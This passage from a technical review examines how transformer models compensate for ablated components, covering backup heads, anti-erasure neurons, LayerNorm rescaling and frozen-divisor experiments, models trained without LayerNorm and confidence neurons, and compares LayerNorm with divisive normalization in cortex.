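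This experiment is an extreme case and provides little evidence about ordinary attention heads. But it shows that a large fall in the divisor doesn't always make a model look less damaged.

### Anti-erasure neurons

Components after an ablated head can also compensate, and one way is to stop cancelling the head's output. McGrath and colleagues found this cancelling, called "erasure", in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to individual neurons and named the loss of erasure "anti-erasure".

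They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired most. On each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so an experimenter who looked only at the layer's total effect would miss the neuron's opposing effect.

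A few neurons can account for much of this repair. On over 40 percent of the selected tokens, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's final MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of one late head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the selected tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in opposite directions, so the contributions of the top neurons can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

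This makes it hard to give anti-erasure a percentage comparable with LayerNorm's 30%. Unlike the final LayerNorm, these neurons can change the order of the model's predictions, because each one raises the scores of some tokens relative to others.

### Backup heads and counterweights

Backup heads stop opposing the answer and also perform the missing task themselves, as the tripled contribution in GPT-2 small suggests. To test whether their response mattered, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so this comparison is weak evidence that the documented backups are special. Holding another eight heads, chosen because their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, lowered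 it by 1.97.

Rushing and Nanda suggest why a model might contain such heads. On ordinary text, the backups sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. They also start to do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The stream may therefore carry a signal that a name still needs copying, and the first head that can copy it may remove that signal. If that head is ablated, the signal stays and a later head copies the name. This would explain self-repair without any mechanism that exists specifically to compensate for damage. It doesn't seem to apply to every task, since Rushing and Nanda's informal observations suggest that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, have no backup.

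Ahmad and colleagues argue that backups do not switch on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. A head counts as a counterweight if its contribution grows as the core's signal weakens, even if it does not oppose the answer in the intact model, so a backup that already contributes a little can qualify.

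An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports a gradual response. When the experimenters weakened the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the length of the backups' output rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original value. The rise is nearly linear, with no sign of a threshold. However, when Ahmad and colleagues tested their rule on doses not used to fit it, a slightly curved line predicted the results better than a straight one.

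Gemma's true-or-false verdicts let us compare a counterweight with LayerNorm directly, because both affect the same margin in the same runs. At a dose of −1, the audited counterweight supplied 0.61 of the remaining 2.80 logits on false statements, about three times the 0.21 from rescaling. On true statements, the counterweight supplied 0.47 of 1.55 logits, while rescaling supplied essentially none. The result might differ after a deletion, which is more likely to reduce the norm of the residual stream.

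Counterweights might also explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so noisy. Resample ablation changes the ablated component's output by a different amount on each token, so even a neuron that compensates in fixed proportion to that change would compensate by a different amount each time. Changes in the LayerNorm scale would add to the variation. To control both sources, a single ablation experiment would have to set the size of the change and freeze the final LayerNorm's denominator.

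## Freezing or removing LayerNorm

Experimenters can separate rescaling from other kinds of compensation by holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during an ablation, or by retraining the model to work without LayerNorm. Freezing the divisor leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the measurement. Retraining produces a new model, in which an ablation cannot change the divisor.

### Replaying the scale from the intact run

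A frozen-divisor experiment compares three runs on the same text. The intact run stores the scale S at every token position of every LayerNorm. The ordinary ablated run removes the component and calculates new scales as usual. The frozen run removes the same component but divides by the stored scales. The readouts of the three runs give the hidden fraction directly:

H = (ordinary − frozen) / (intact − frozen)

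In the earlier example, a head supplies 1 logit out of 10 and g is 1.048. The readout is 10 in the intact run, 9.43 in the ordinary ablated run and 9 in the frozen run, so H is 0.43.

Dividing the ordinary ablated logits by g gives the same logits as freezing only the final LayerNorm, apart from the constants β_t, so no separate run is needed. Freezing the inner LayerNorms requires another run because it changes the inputs to later components.

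*Conditional Co-Ablation* checks the software by replaying the stored values without ablating anything. This should reproduce the original logits, and in GPT-2 small it did so to within 0.001. In another test, freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts made almost no difference to how well backup heads could be detected. Freezing the mean lets through changes along the vector of ones that centring would normally remove, so freezing only the denominator is the cleaner control. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, also freezes only the denominator.

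Later heads and MLP layers still respond to the ablation when the divisor is frozen. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculated every component's contribution at the intact run's final scale and attributed the remainder to normalization. In GPT-2 XL, they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the margin between the right and wrong names. Heads that normally suppress the right name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for the final normalization.

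As more heads were ablated, the normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, about 5 percent of the intact margin. Beyond about 140 heads it became slightly negative, so rescaling added to the loss.

### What each version measures

The frozen run measures how much the component itself wrote to the output, while the ordinary ablated run shows what the model would do without it. The two results can even have opposite signs, as in the earlier example, where a component supplied 2 percent of a logit but removing it raised the logit.

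Whether to freeze LayerNorm's scales during ablation depends on the purpose. A company that prunes heads to save money will run a model that recomputes its scales, so ordinary ablation is the relevant test. A researcher who wants to know which heads supplied a name needs to freeze the scales, because rescaling adds no information about the name.

Contributions to a logit can also be added together when the divisor is frozen. In the earlier example of 100 equal components at right angles to one another, they sum to the whole logit. If the divisor is recomputed after each ablation, the losses from ablating the components one at a time sum to only about half the logit, although removing all 100 would remove all of it.

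The frozen result comes from a computation that the model never performs, in which the stored scale no longer matches the length of the stream, so it isn't clearly the true effect of the ablation. In the ordinary result, the effect attributed to the ablated component includes changes in how strongly LayerNorm amplifies everything else.

Researchers use the term "direct effect" differently. Rushing and Nanda calculate a head's direct effect at the original LayerNorm scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* uses the term for the change in the logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final residual stream and the scale is recomputed. It treats the calculation with the frozen scale, called direct logit attribution, as an approximation to that change.

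The paper compares the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens each. The average gap between them was 49 percent of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

If rescaling hid the same share of every head's contribution, a gap of 49 percent would correspond to an H of 0.33. This is close to Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 percent, but the match may be a coincidence. The 49 percent includes cases where rescaling exaggerates a contribution as well as cases where it hides one. It also covers all tokens, including those where a head contributes very little, and depends on where the logits' zero is set.

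### Why gradients underrate a component

Ablating every component separately is slow in a large model. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the model's output is to a tiny change in each component's output. Multiplying that sensitivity by the component's output estimates the effect of removing the component.

LayerNorm distorts this estimate more than it distorts an ablation. As the earlier derivation showed, the division completely hides a small change along the residual stream. The gradient describes only small changes, so it assumes that the same rule holds for the removal of the whole component. For the component in the earlier table with 0.3 times the length of the stream and a 10 percent share of the logit, the results are:

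| Method | Loss of the logit |
|---|---|
| Gradient, with the divisor allowed to change | 1% |
| Ablation, with the divisor recomputed | 5.7% |
| Gradient or ablation, with the divisor frozen | 10% |

The ordinary gradient therefore underrates this component even as a prediction of the ordinary ablation.

Scaling up the whole stream by 1 percent leaves the logits unchanged, because LayerNorm divides out the increase. The ordinary gradient estimates for all the components that write to the stream therefore add up to zero, even if the logit is 10. With the divisor frozen, they add up to 10, again leaving out the constant β_t.

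*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass. The forward pass and the model's output stay the same. An earlier method used the same rule, but it also treated attention weights as constants, which discards information about why a head attends where it does.

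Their method, GIM, combines the LayerNorm freeze with two other corrections, one of which applies to multiplication. Suppose a signal of 3 feeds both a query with a weight of 4 and a key with a weight of 5. Their product is 12 × 15, or 180, so removing the signal would lower the product by 180. The gradient-based estimate is 360, because it adds the signal's effect through the query to its effect through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such steps.

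GIM's other correction is for a second divisor, the one in attention's softmax. Softmax turns a head's scores into weights by dividing each exponentiated score by the sum of them all. Suppose two positions hold the same information and receive weights of 0.5 each. Removing one score raises the other position's weight to 1, so the head's output doesn't change. This is the toy case from the start, with an H of 1. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. GIM makes the weights more even during the backward pass, so that the gradient better reflects what would happen if both scores were removed.

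They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which checks whether a method can find the connections in a model that matter for a task. One of its measures, CPR, compares the performance of the selected circuits with that of the whole model. GIM's CPR averaged 2.13 across four models and several tasks, and the next best method with results for all of them averaged 1.56. On GPT-2, a much slower method that tests each connection separately slightly outscored GIM, 2.30 to 2.24. On the benchmark's other measure, GIM was about level with an existing gradient method.

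These scores do not isolate the LayerNorm freeze. For that, Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time in a cheaper test, which ranked the words in a model's input by importance. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the results were:

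| Model | Comprehensiveness, with freeze | Without | Sufficiency, with freeze | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The freeze helped a lot in most cases, but the larger Qwen model's comprehensiveness was as good or better without it on all six datasets.

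Treating the divisor as fixed gives better predictions even though the model's divisor changes. One likely reason is that these tests remove many parts together. When components overlap, each can look unimportant to an ordinary gradient because shrinking any one of them would amplify the rest, but that amplification cannot replace them all. The circuit benchmark also replaces the removed outputs with outputs from a different input, which should restore much of the stream's length and keep g close to 1.

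### Training a model to work without LayerNorm

Replaying the scales from an intact run requires a new set for every text. A more drastic approach replaces each scale with a constant, such as its average over many texts. This makes H zero for that step, as with batch normalization.

Heimersheim found that making this replacement everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small. Its cross-entropy loss, normally about 3, stayed far above 20 or could no longer be calculated. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The first token in a text causes particular trouble because its scale is much larger than the other tokens' scales.

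The model did recover when Heimersheim removed the LayerNorms gradually while continuing to train it. He first removed those before the MLP layers, then those before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. The first token and the end-of-text marker had their own constants until near the end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one GPU. On the Pile, the best version had a loss of 2.90, compared with 2.85 for a model that received the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms. Heimersheim estimates that the difference is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

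*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The main addition was a penalty during training on differences in scale between token positions, without which the procedure had failed in the larger models. The losses below are for a version of the Pile without sequences that contain tokens missing from the new training text:

| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
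|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means that the model assigns about 2.5 percent less probability to the correct token, as a geometric average. Longer training did not close the gap with models that kept LayerNorm.

The XL model also failed badly on a few sequences in the unfiltered Pile. Its median loss there was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* attributes the high mean to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. This is plausible because, without a final division, a residual stream with an unusually large norm produces unusually large logits.

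Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Its attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a position a weight of exactly zero. The loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. The removal involved another 5,000 training steps that the source model did not receive, and this extra training may have offset part of the harm. Somani wanted a model whose behaviour could be formally proved by computer. Without the final division, each logit is a linear function of the residual stream, so he could calculate exactly how large a disturbance could be without changing the model's choice.

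These results show that models of this size perform only slightly worse without a changing divisor. They are weaker evidence of how the original models work. Heimersheim argues that freezing LayerNorm in other experiments probably hides nothing important, because GPT-2 adapts so easily. But GPT-2 had to be retrained to adapt, and retraining may have moved a function elsewhere or removed it.

Removing LayerNorm does change some of the model's internals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, and many attention heads attend heavily to that token. In the LayerNorm-free version, the vector's length stays between about 300 and 500. The proportion of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 percent.

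### Exact attribution, but no better patching

Direct logit attribution matches the effect of subtracting a head from the final stream once the final division is removed. In GPT-2 small, the gap between the two fell from 49 percent to 0.00 percent. The gap was 58 percent in a version that kept LayerNorm but had the same amount of extra training, so the training alone does not explain the improvement. The two calculations are algebraically the same when the last step is linear, so the zero mainly confirms that the removal worked.

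More surprisingly, removing LayerNorm did not clearly change the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. The experimenters tested it on 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, replacing the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. The average improvement across layers, compared with the model that had extra training but kept LayerNorm, was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

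This is consistent with the gains Edin and colleagues report from freezing the scale. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and a gradient also passes through attention and the MLP layers, which remain nonlinear without LayerNorm. Edin and colleagues also corrected some of those other steps, and found that the freeze and the correction for multiplication worked considerably better together than separately. The two experiments also used different measures of success.

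### Confidence neurons

Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, act mainly through the divisor, as described earlier, so freezing it makes them appear to have almost no effect.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes how the first example was found. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. This effect could therefore hardly change the probabilities.

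When the experimenters forced this neuron to be more active, the final LayerNorm scale rose sharply and the logits moved closer together. The ranking of the tokens barely changed, but their probabilities became more even. A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the scale and made the model more confident. The experimenters set these activations artificially, and in some cases making the first neuron more active made the probabilities less even instead.

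Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the idea on ordinary text by using the frozen divisor. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed in either direction, first with the final scale recomputed and then with it frozen. The share of the neuron's effect that runs through the scale is

1 − (change with the scale frozen / change with the scale recomputed)

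On 25,600 tokens, the two changes did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen.

Entropy neurons can change the scale without directly changing the logits because they write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding matrix barely converts into logits. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns a vector of 768 entries into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the vector space have almost no effect on any of them. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

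A simple example shows why such a neuron might be useful. Suppose one token leads its only rival by 3 logits when the neuron is active and by 3.3 when it is ablated. The neuron then raises the loss by 0.012 if the leading token is right and lowers it by 0.288 if that token is wrong. At this level of confidence, the neuron lowers the average loss whenever the model is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time.

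The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small behaves similarly, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and limiting it when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is also more active when text repeats and the next token is therefore easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the repetition, held the neuron at or below its average activation from the first reading. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, fell by as much as 70 percent.

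In a model without LayerNorm, these neurons have no scale to change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating any of the three strongest raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also weaker in the model that only received extra training, so the extra training accounts for some of the change.

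The LayerNorm-free model was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034. The original's was probably 0.019, since the paper prints 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The loss of the confidence neurons may not explain all of these differences, because the attention and MLP layers also receive input vectors whose length now varies.

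### Self-repair without LayerNorm

If the final LayerNorm causes part of self-repair, a model without LayerNorm should lack that part. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this, although such models are freely available.

The closest evidence comes from Somani, who tested whether his model could close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double. When he zero-ablated two attention heads from the circuit he had selected, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. When he ablated the whole selected circuit, it chose correctly on 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

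The model had no LayerNorm, so LayerNorm cannot have preserved those 1,256 answers. But the test counts only right and wrong choices, which a final LayerNorm would hardly have affected. It also doesn't show whether the remaining components contributed more after the ablation or were already strong enough to give the right answer alone. Only an increase in their contribution would count as self-repair.

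A direct test could compare three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, a version trained further with LayerNorm, and a version without LayerNorm. It would resample-ablate the same heads on the same tokens in each version, then compare the fall in the correct token's logit with the fall predicted from each head's direct effect. In the two versions with LayerNorm, repeating the ablations with the final LayerNorm's scale frozen would separate the effect of rescaling from the responses of later components.

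Suppose a head in the original model has a direct effect of 1 logit and a self-repair of 0.6 logits, of which 0.3 comes from rescaling. If later components behave the same way without LayerNorm, self-repair should drop to 0.3. If it stays near 0.6, other components probably came to supply the missing 0.3 during the extra training. Comparing the original with the version that was trained further but kept its LayerNorms would show how much the extra training alone changes self-repair.

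The experimenter should express each result as a share of the direct effect, because the LayerNorm-free model is more confident and may have larger logits. Publishing the full distribution of values across tokens, instead of a clipped average, would also help. Neurons in the last MLP layer can be used to check the code. Their output reaches only the final residual stream, so without LayerNorm their self-repair must be zero, and any other value would suggest a mistake.

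## The cortical divisor and LayerNorm compared

LayerNorm and the cortical normalization equation have nearly the same form. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote both as special cases of one formula. It takes the input z_j to unit j, subtracts the average input over a set of units A, and divides the result by a measure of the activity in a set B:

v_j = z_j − mean of z over A

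output_j = v_j / √(σ² + mean of v² over B)

In LayerNorm, A and B contain every unit in the layer, and σ is zero. In divisive normalization, A and B contain only the units within a chosen distance of unit j, and σ can be above zero.

Unlike LayerNorm, the cortical equation does not subtract the mean or take a square root. If we remove the mean subtraction from LayerNorm and square its output, we get the cortical equation with an exponent of 2, apart from constant factors. In the recurrent circuit of Rawat and colleagues, the firing rates follow the cortical equation, and the membrane potentials settle at z_i/√(σ² + Σ_j w_ij z_j²), which is RMSNorm with a constant and pool weights added.

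Ren and colleagues also tried adding a σ to LayerNorm. In a small network that classified photographs into ten categories, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 80.8 percent. In a recurrent language model, perplexity fell from 119.2 to 102.5 (lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word). The modified LayerNorm also lacked the usual gains and biases, so σ may not explain the whole improvement. Neither network was a transformer.

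Part of their explanation is that dividing by the standard deviation discards the input's overall size, whereas a divisor with a constant preserves it. This also matters for ablation, because a loss can show up in the overall size of the output only if the division preserves some of the input's size.

### Different origins

In *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz object that the two computations were developed for different reasons. Neuroscientists proposed divisive normalization to explain recorded responses, while LayerNorm's inventors wanted faster training. Rawat and colleagues accept LayerNorm as an instance of divisive normalization but call its use in deep learning ad hoc.

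The objection doesn't affect H, which depends only on the arithmetic, but it explains why the details differ, since nobody designed LayerNorm's pool to resemble a neuron's surroundings. LayerNorm always pools the whole vector, whereas in the V1 models that Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz build on, neurons with receptive fields around the centre join the pool only to the extent that their responses are statistically related to those at the centre. Silencing these surrounding neurons might therefore release a central neuron from suppression when the image is a uniform texture, but not when an object's edge separates centre from surround.

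In *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021) match artificial and biological normalization methods at four scales: a single neuron's activity, its synaptic weights, a layer and a whole network. They call the two functionally equivalent because both push a network towards using all its neurons equally. They also developed an algorithm based on synaptic scaling, which performed competitively with existing normalization methods on several datasets.

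We can infer little about H from this kind of equivalence. Synaptic scaling is too slow to affect H, and two networks that use their neurons equally in the long run can still respond quite differently in the first tenth of a second after silencing.

### Training inhibitory units to replace LayerNorm

In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether inhibitory units could do what LayerNorm does. Their networks had separate excitatory and inhibitory units and learned to classify small pictures of clothing, with the brightness of the pictures varied at random. Built-in LayerNorm improved accuracy, especially when brightness varied a lot.

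They then replaced LayerNorm with two groups of inhibitory units, one that subtracted from the excitatory units' input and one that divided it. The inhibitory units learned only to bring the layer's average activity close to 0 and its average squared activity close to 1. The units achieved this, but the networks still classified the pictures less accurately than those with built-in LayerNorm.

The difference came from the error signals that travel backwards through a network during training. LayerNorm rescales these signals, subtracts their mean, and removes the part that lies along the layer's normalized activity. Eyono and colleagues added each of these operations separately to the networks with inhibitory units. Subtracting the mean was enough to match LayerNorm's accuracy, and the other two had little effect.

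Removing the component along the activity is the backward-pass counterpart of the rule by which LayerNorm hides small losses, so the property that hides a loss seems to have contributed little to learning in this task. Eyono and colleagues acknowledge that the task favours subtracting the mean, because a brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel. They present their circuit as a high-level hypothesis, not a physiological mechanism.

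The circuit is also a clear example of a feedforward divisor. Built-in LayerNorm calculates its divisor from the layer's own inputs, whereas the inhibitory units predict it from the previous layer's activity. If an experimenter sets one excitatory unit's input to zero, the built-in divisor usually falls but the predicted one stays the same. The predicted divisor would therefore hide none of the loss, even if the two networks had identical activity when intact.

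### The two divisors side by side

| | Cortex | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| What is pooled | Activity of nearby neurons, and sometimes of neurons further away | All entries of the residual stream at one token position, after centring |
| Pool weights | Can differ between neurons and perhaps between images | Equal |
| Exponent and root | Exponent of about 2 on average in V1; no root in the firing-rate equation | Squares, then a square root |
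| Additive constant | σ, comparable to the drive from a moderate stimulus | Tiny, only to prevent division by zero |
| Where the divisor acts | On a neuron's response or its inputs, partly before signals reach the cortex | On a copy of the stream before each layer, and on the final stream |
| Delay | Probably tens of milliseconds if the divisor is recurrent | None; each division uses the current scale |
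| Must silencing change it? | Only if it depends on the silenced neurons' spikes | Yes, unless the centred stream keeps its length |
| Can experimenters freeze it? | Not directly | Yes, by replaying the stored scale |

Treating cortex as a single case leaves out a lot of variation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports clear differences in the scale, tuning and timing of normalization within V1. The timing differs even between two of V1's output layers, 2/3 and 4B. Silencing the same neurons could therefore produce different rescaling factors in different layers and at different times.

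The answer for cortex in the row on silencing is conditional because, as Song and colleagues note, researchers still disagree about the source of normalization. Morone, Rawat and colleagues (2025) list several candidates in *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization*. One is synaptic depression, in which synapses from the thalamus weaken with use. Silencing cortical neurons would not directly change such a divisor. Another is recurrent amplification, which boosts weak inputs more than strong ones and depends on cortical spikes.

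### The same loss in both equations

Suppose an experimenter silences a tenth of the pooled squared activity. In cortex, this means silencing neurons that supply a tenth of the pool sum. In a transformer, it means silencing a component whose output supplies a tenth of the stream's squared length and is at right angles to the rest of the stream.

Morone and colleagues give a σ of about 0.1 for V1, on a scale where each neuron's drive runs from 0 to 1. In the table, "drive" is the square root of the sum of the squared drives in the pool. "Total" is the summed firing for cortex and the average squared entry for LayerNorm. That average is 1, and LayerNorm's constant is 0.00001, the value Eyono and colleagues used.

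| | Pooled activity divided by constant | Loss of total | H | H if only half of the pool sum depends on cortical spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, drive of 0.03 | 0.09 | 9.3% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Cortex, drive of 0.1 | 1 | 5.3% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Cortex, drive of 0.3 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Cortex, drive of 1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| LayerNorm | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1.00 | Does not apply |

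The first two result columns assume that the whole cortical pool sum depends on cortical spikes. If none of it does, the loss is 10 percent and H is 0 at every drive.

LayerNorm always behaves the way a cortical pool does under extremely strong drive. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) describes RMSNorm, before its gains are applied, as a projection onto a sphere. Cortex comes close to such a projection only when the stimulus is strong and the divisor depends on the silenced cells.

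However, a logit doesn't measure the total. It reads the stream along one direction, and rescaling can't restore a direction. In this example, the normalized vector regains its old length but points 18 degrees away from where it pointed before. The effect on a logit depends on how much of it the ablated component had supplied:

| Share of the logit from the component | Logit left, divisor frozen | Logit left, divisor recomputed | H |
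|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.04 | 5.4 |

So the same ablation can give an H close to 0 for one token's logit and well above 1 for another's, even though LayerNorm restores the vector's length completely.

The square root in LayerNorm also makes its compensation smaller. Under strong drive, each surviving neuron fires about 11 percent more, but each entry of the residual stream grows by only 5.4 percent. A downstream neuron that took 10 percent of its input from the silenced cells therefore recovers nearly all of what it lost, while a logit that took 10 percent from the ablated component recovers only about half.

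A downstream neuron that depends mainly on the silenced cells can lose as much as a logit. The summed response of V1 looks well protected partly because it adds up the same quantities that appear in the divisor. A fair comparison between the two fields would require similar readouts, such as a total or a selective weighted sum for both.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The calculation assumes that silencing one part leaves the drive to every remaining part unchanged. This is exactly true for a component that feeds only the final residual stream, but it's unlikely to hold for neighbouring neurons in cortex. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* cites evidence that recurrent excitation dominates cortical circuits. If so, silencing some neurons also removes excitation from others, as happened when researchers destroyed a few touch neurons in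 mice.

Morone and colleagues show when such connections might overwhelm normalization. They added random connections, with excitation and inhibition in balance, between the excitatory neurons of a model circuit. Average responses still followed the normalization equation, but individual neurons departed from it. Morone and colleagues count normalization as lost when the standard deviation of a neuron's response across random networks equals its mean. This happens when the strength of the connections, Δ, exceeds roughly

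√2 · s / (1 − s), where s = √(σ² + drive²)

With σ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.16 for a drive of 0.01 and 0.65 for a drive of 0.3. It grows without bound as s approaches 1.

The normalization equation is therefore least reliable for weak stimuli, where it already predicts little hiding. Near the limit, the circuit also takes much longer to settle, which would make it harder to separate an instantaneous effect from a slower one. These results come from circuits with random connections. Real neurons with similar preferences tend to excite one another, so real circuits may depart from the equation more systematically.

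Each neuron adds a squared term to the cortical pool, so if nothing else changes, removing a neuron can only lower the divisor. But removing a transformer component can raise LayerNorm's divisor if the component was partly cancelling what others had written to the residual stream.

Confidence neurons in transformers, which act mainly through the LayerNorm scale, are a partial counterpart to cortical inhibitory neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The counterpart is partial because a confidence neuron changes the divisor through its own output, whereas a cortical inhibitory neuron passes on activity from the many cells that excite it. Silencing one inhibitory neuron can therefore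 weaken the influence of that whole pool of cells.

Experimenters can read LayerNorm's scale directly, but they have to infer the cortical divisor from firing rates, which also depend on the drive. An H measured in cortex is therefore much less certain than one measured in a transformer.

### What each field can borrow

Just as neuroscientists record individual surviving neurons, researchers who study transformers could report how much each remaining component's direct effect changes after an ablation, much as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did for groups of heads. This would help separate rescaling from backup, which a single logit combines. Direct effects that all grow by the same factor suggest rescaling, while one that grows much more than the rest probably belongs to a backup.

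The same test works in cortex, where lost excitation should change the ratios between survivors but a shared divisor should not.

Neuroscientists could estimate the result for a frozen divisor even though they can't freeze one. Suppose a population's summed response falls from 100 to 95 spikes per second, and surviving neurons whose drive hasn't changed respond 6 percent more strongly. With a frozen divisor, the summed response would be 95 divided by 1.06, or about 90 spikes per second. The expected loss is then about 10 and the measured loss is 5, so H is about 0.5.

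Surviving neurons with an unchanged drive are hard to find. The fly's antennal lobe is the most promising place to look, because Olsen and colleagues could manipulate a projection neuron's direct input separately from its lateral input. They found that lateral inhibition raises the amount of direct input a projection neuron needs to reach saturation, much as a larger σ would. In mammalian cortex, neurons far from the silenced patch are more likely to keep their drive, but their pools may also contain fewer of the silenced cells, in which case the estimate would miss some of the rescaling.

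Researchers in both fields could also silence a part in steps. The table's cortical columns show the loss of summed response as more of the pool falls silent, with P = 9σ². Its transformer columns show the loss as the earlier component, which supplies a tenth of both the logit and the stream's squared length, becomes weaker.

| Amount removed | Cortex, recurrent divisor | Cortex, feedforward divisor | Logit, divisor recomputed | Logit, divisor frozen |
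|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 50% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 90% | 4.1% | 9% |

When the divisor depends on the silenced part, the loss starts small and then grows faster than the amount removed. With a feedforward or frozen divisor, the loss grows linearly. A curve alone doesn't prove that rescaling is responsible, because a backup with limited capacity would also produce one. The ratios among the surviving parts would help tell the two apart.

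In a transformer, the experimenter can set each level of silencing exactly by multiplying the component's output by a number. Stronger light in cortex also silences a wider area, so the experimenter would have to measure how much activity was lost at each light level.
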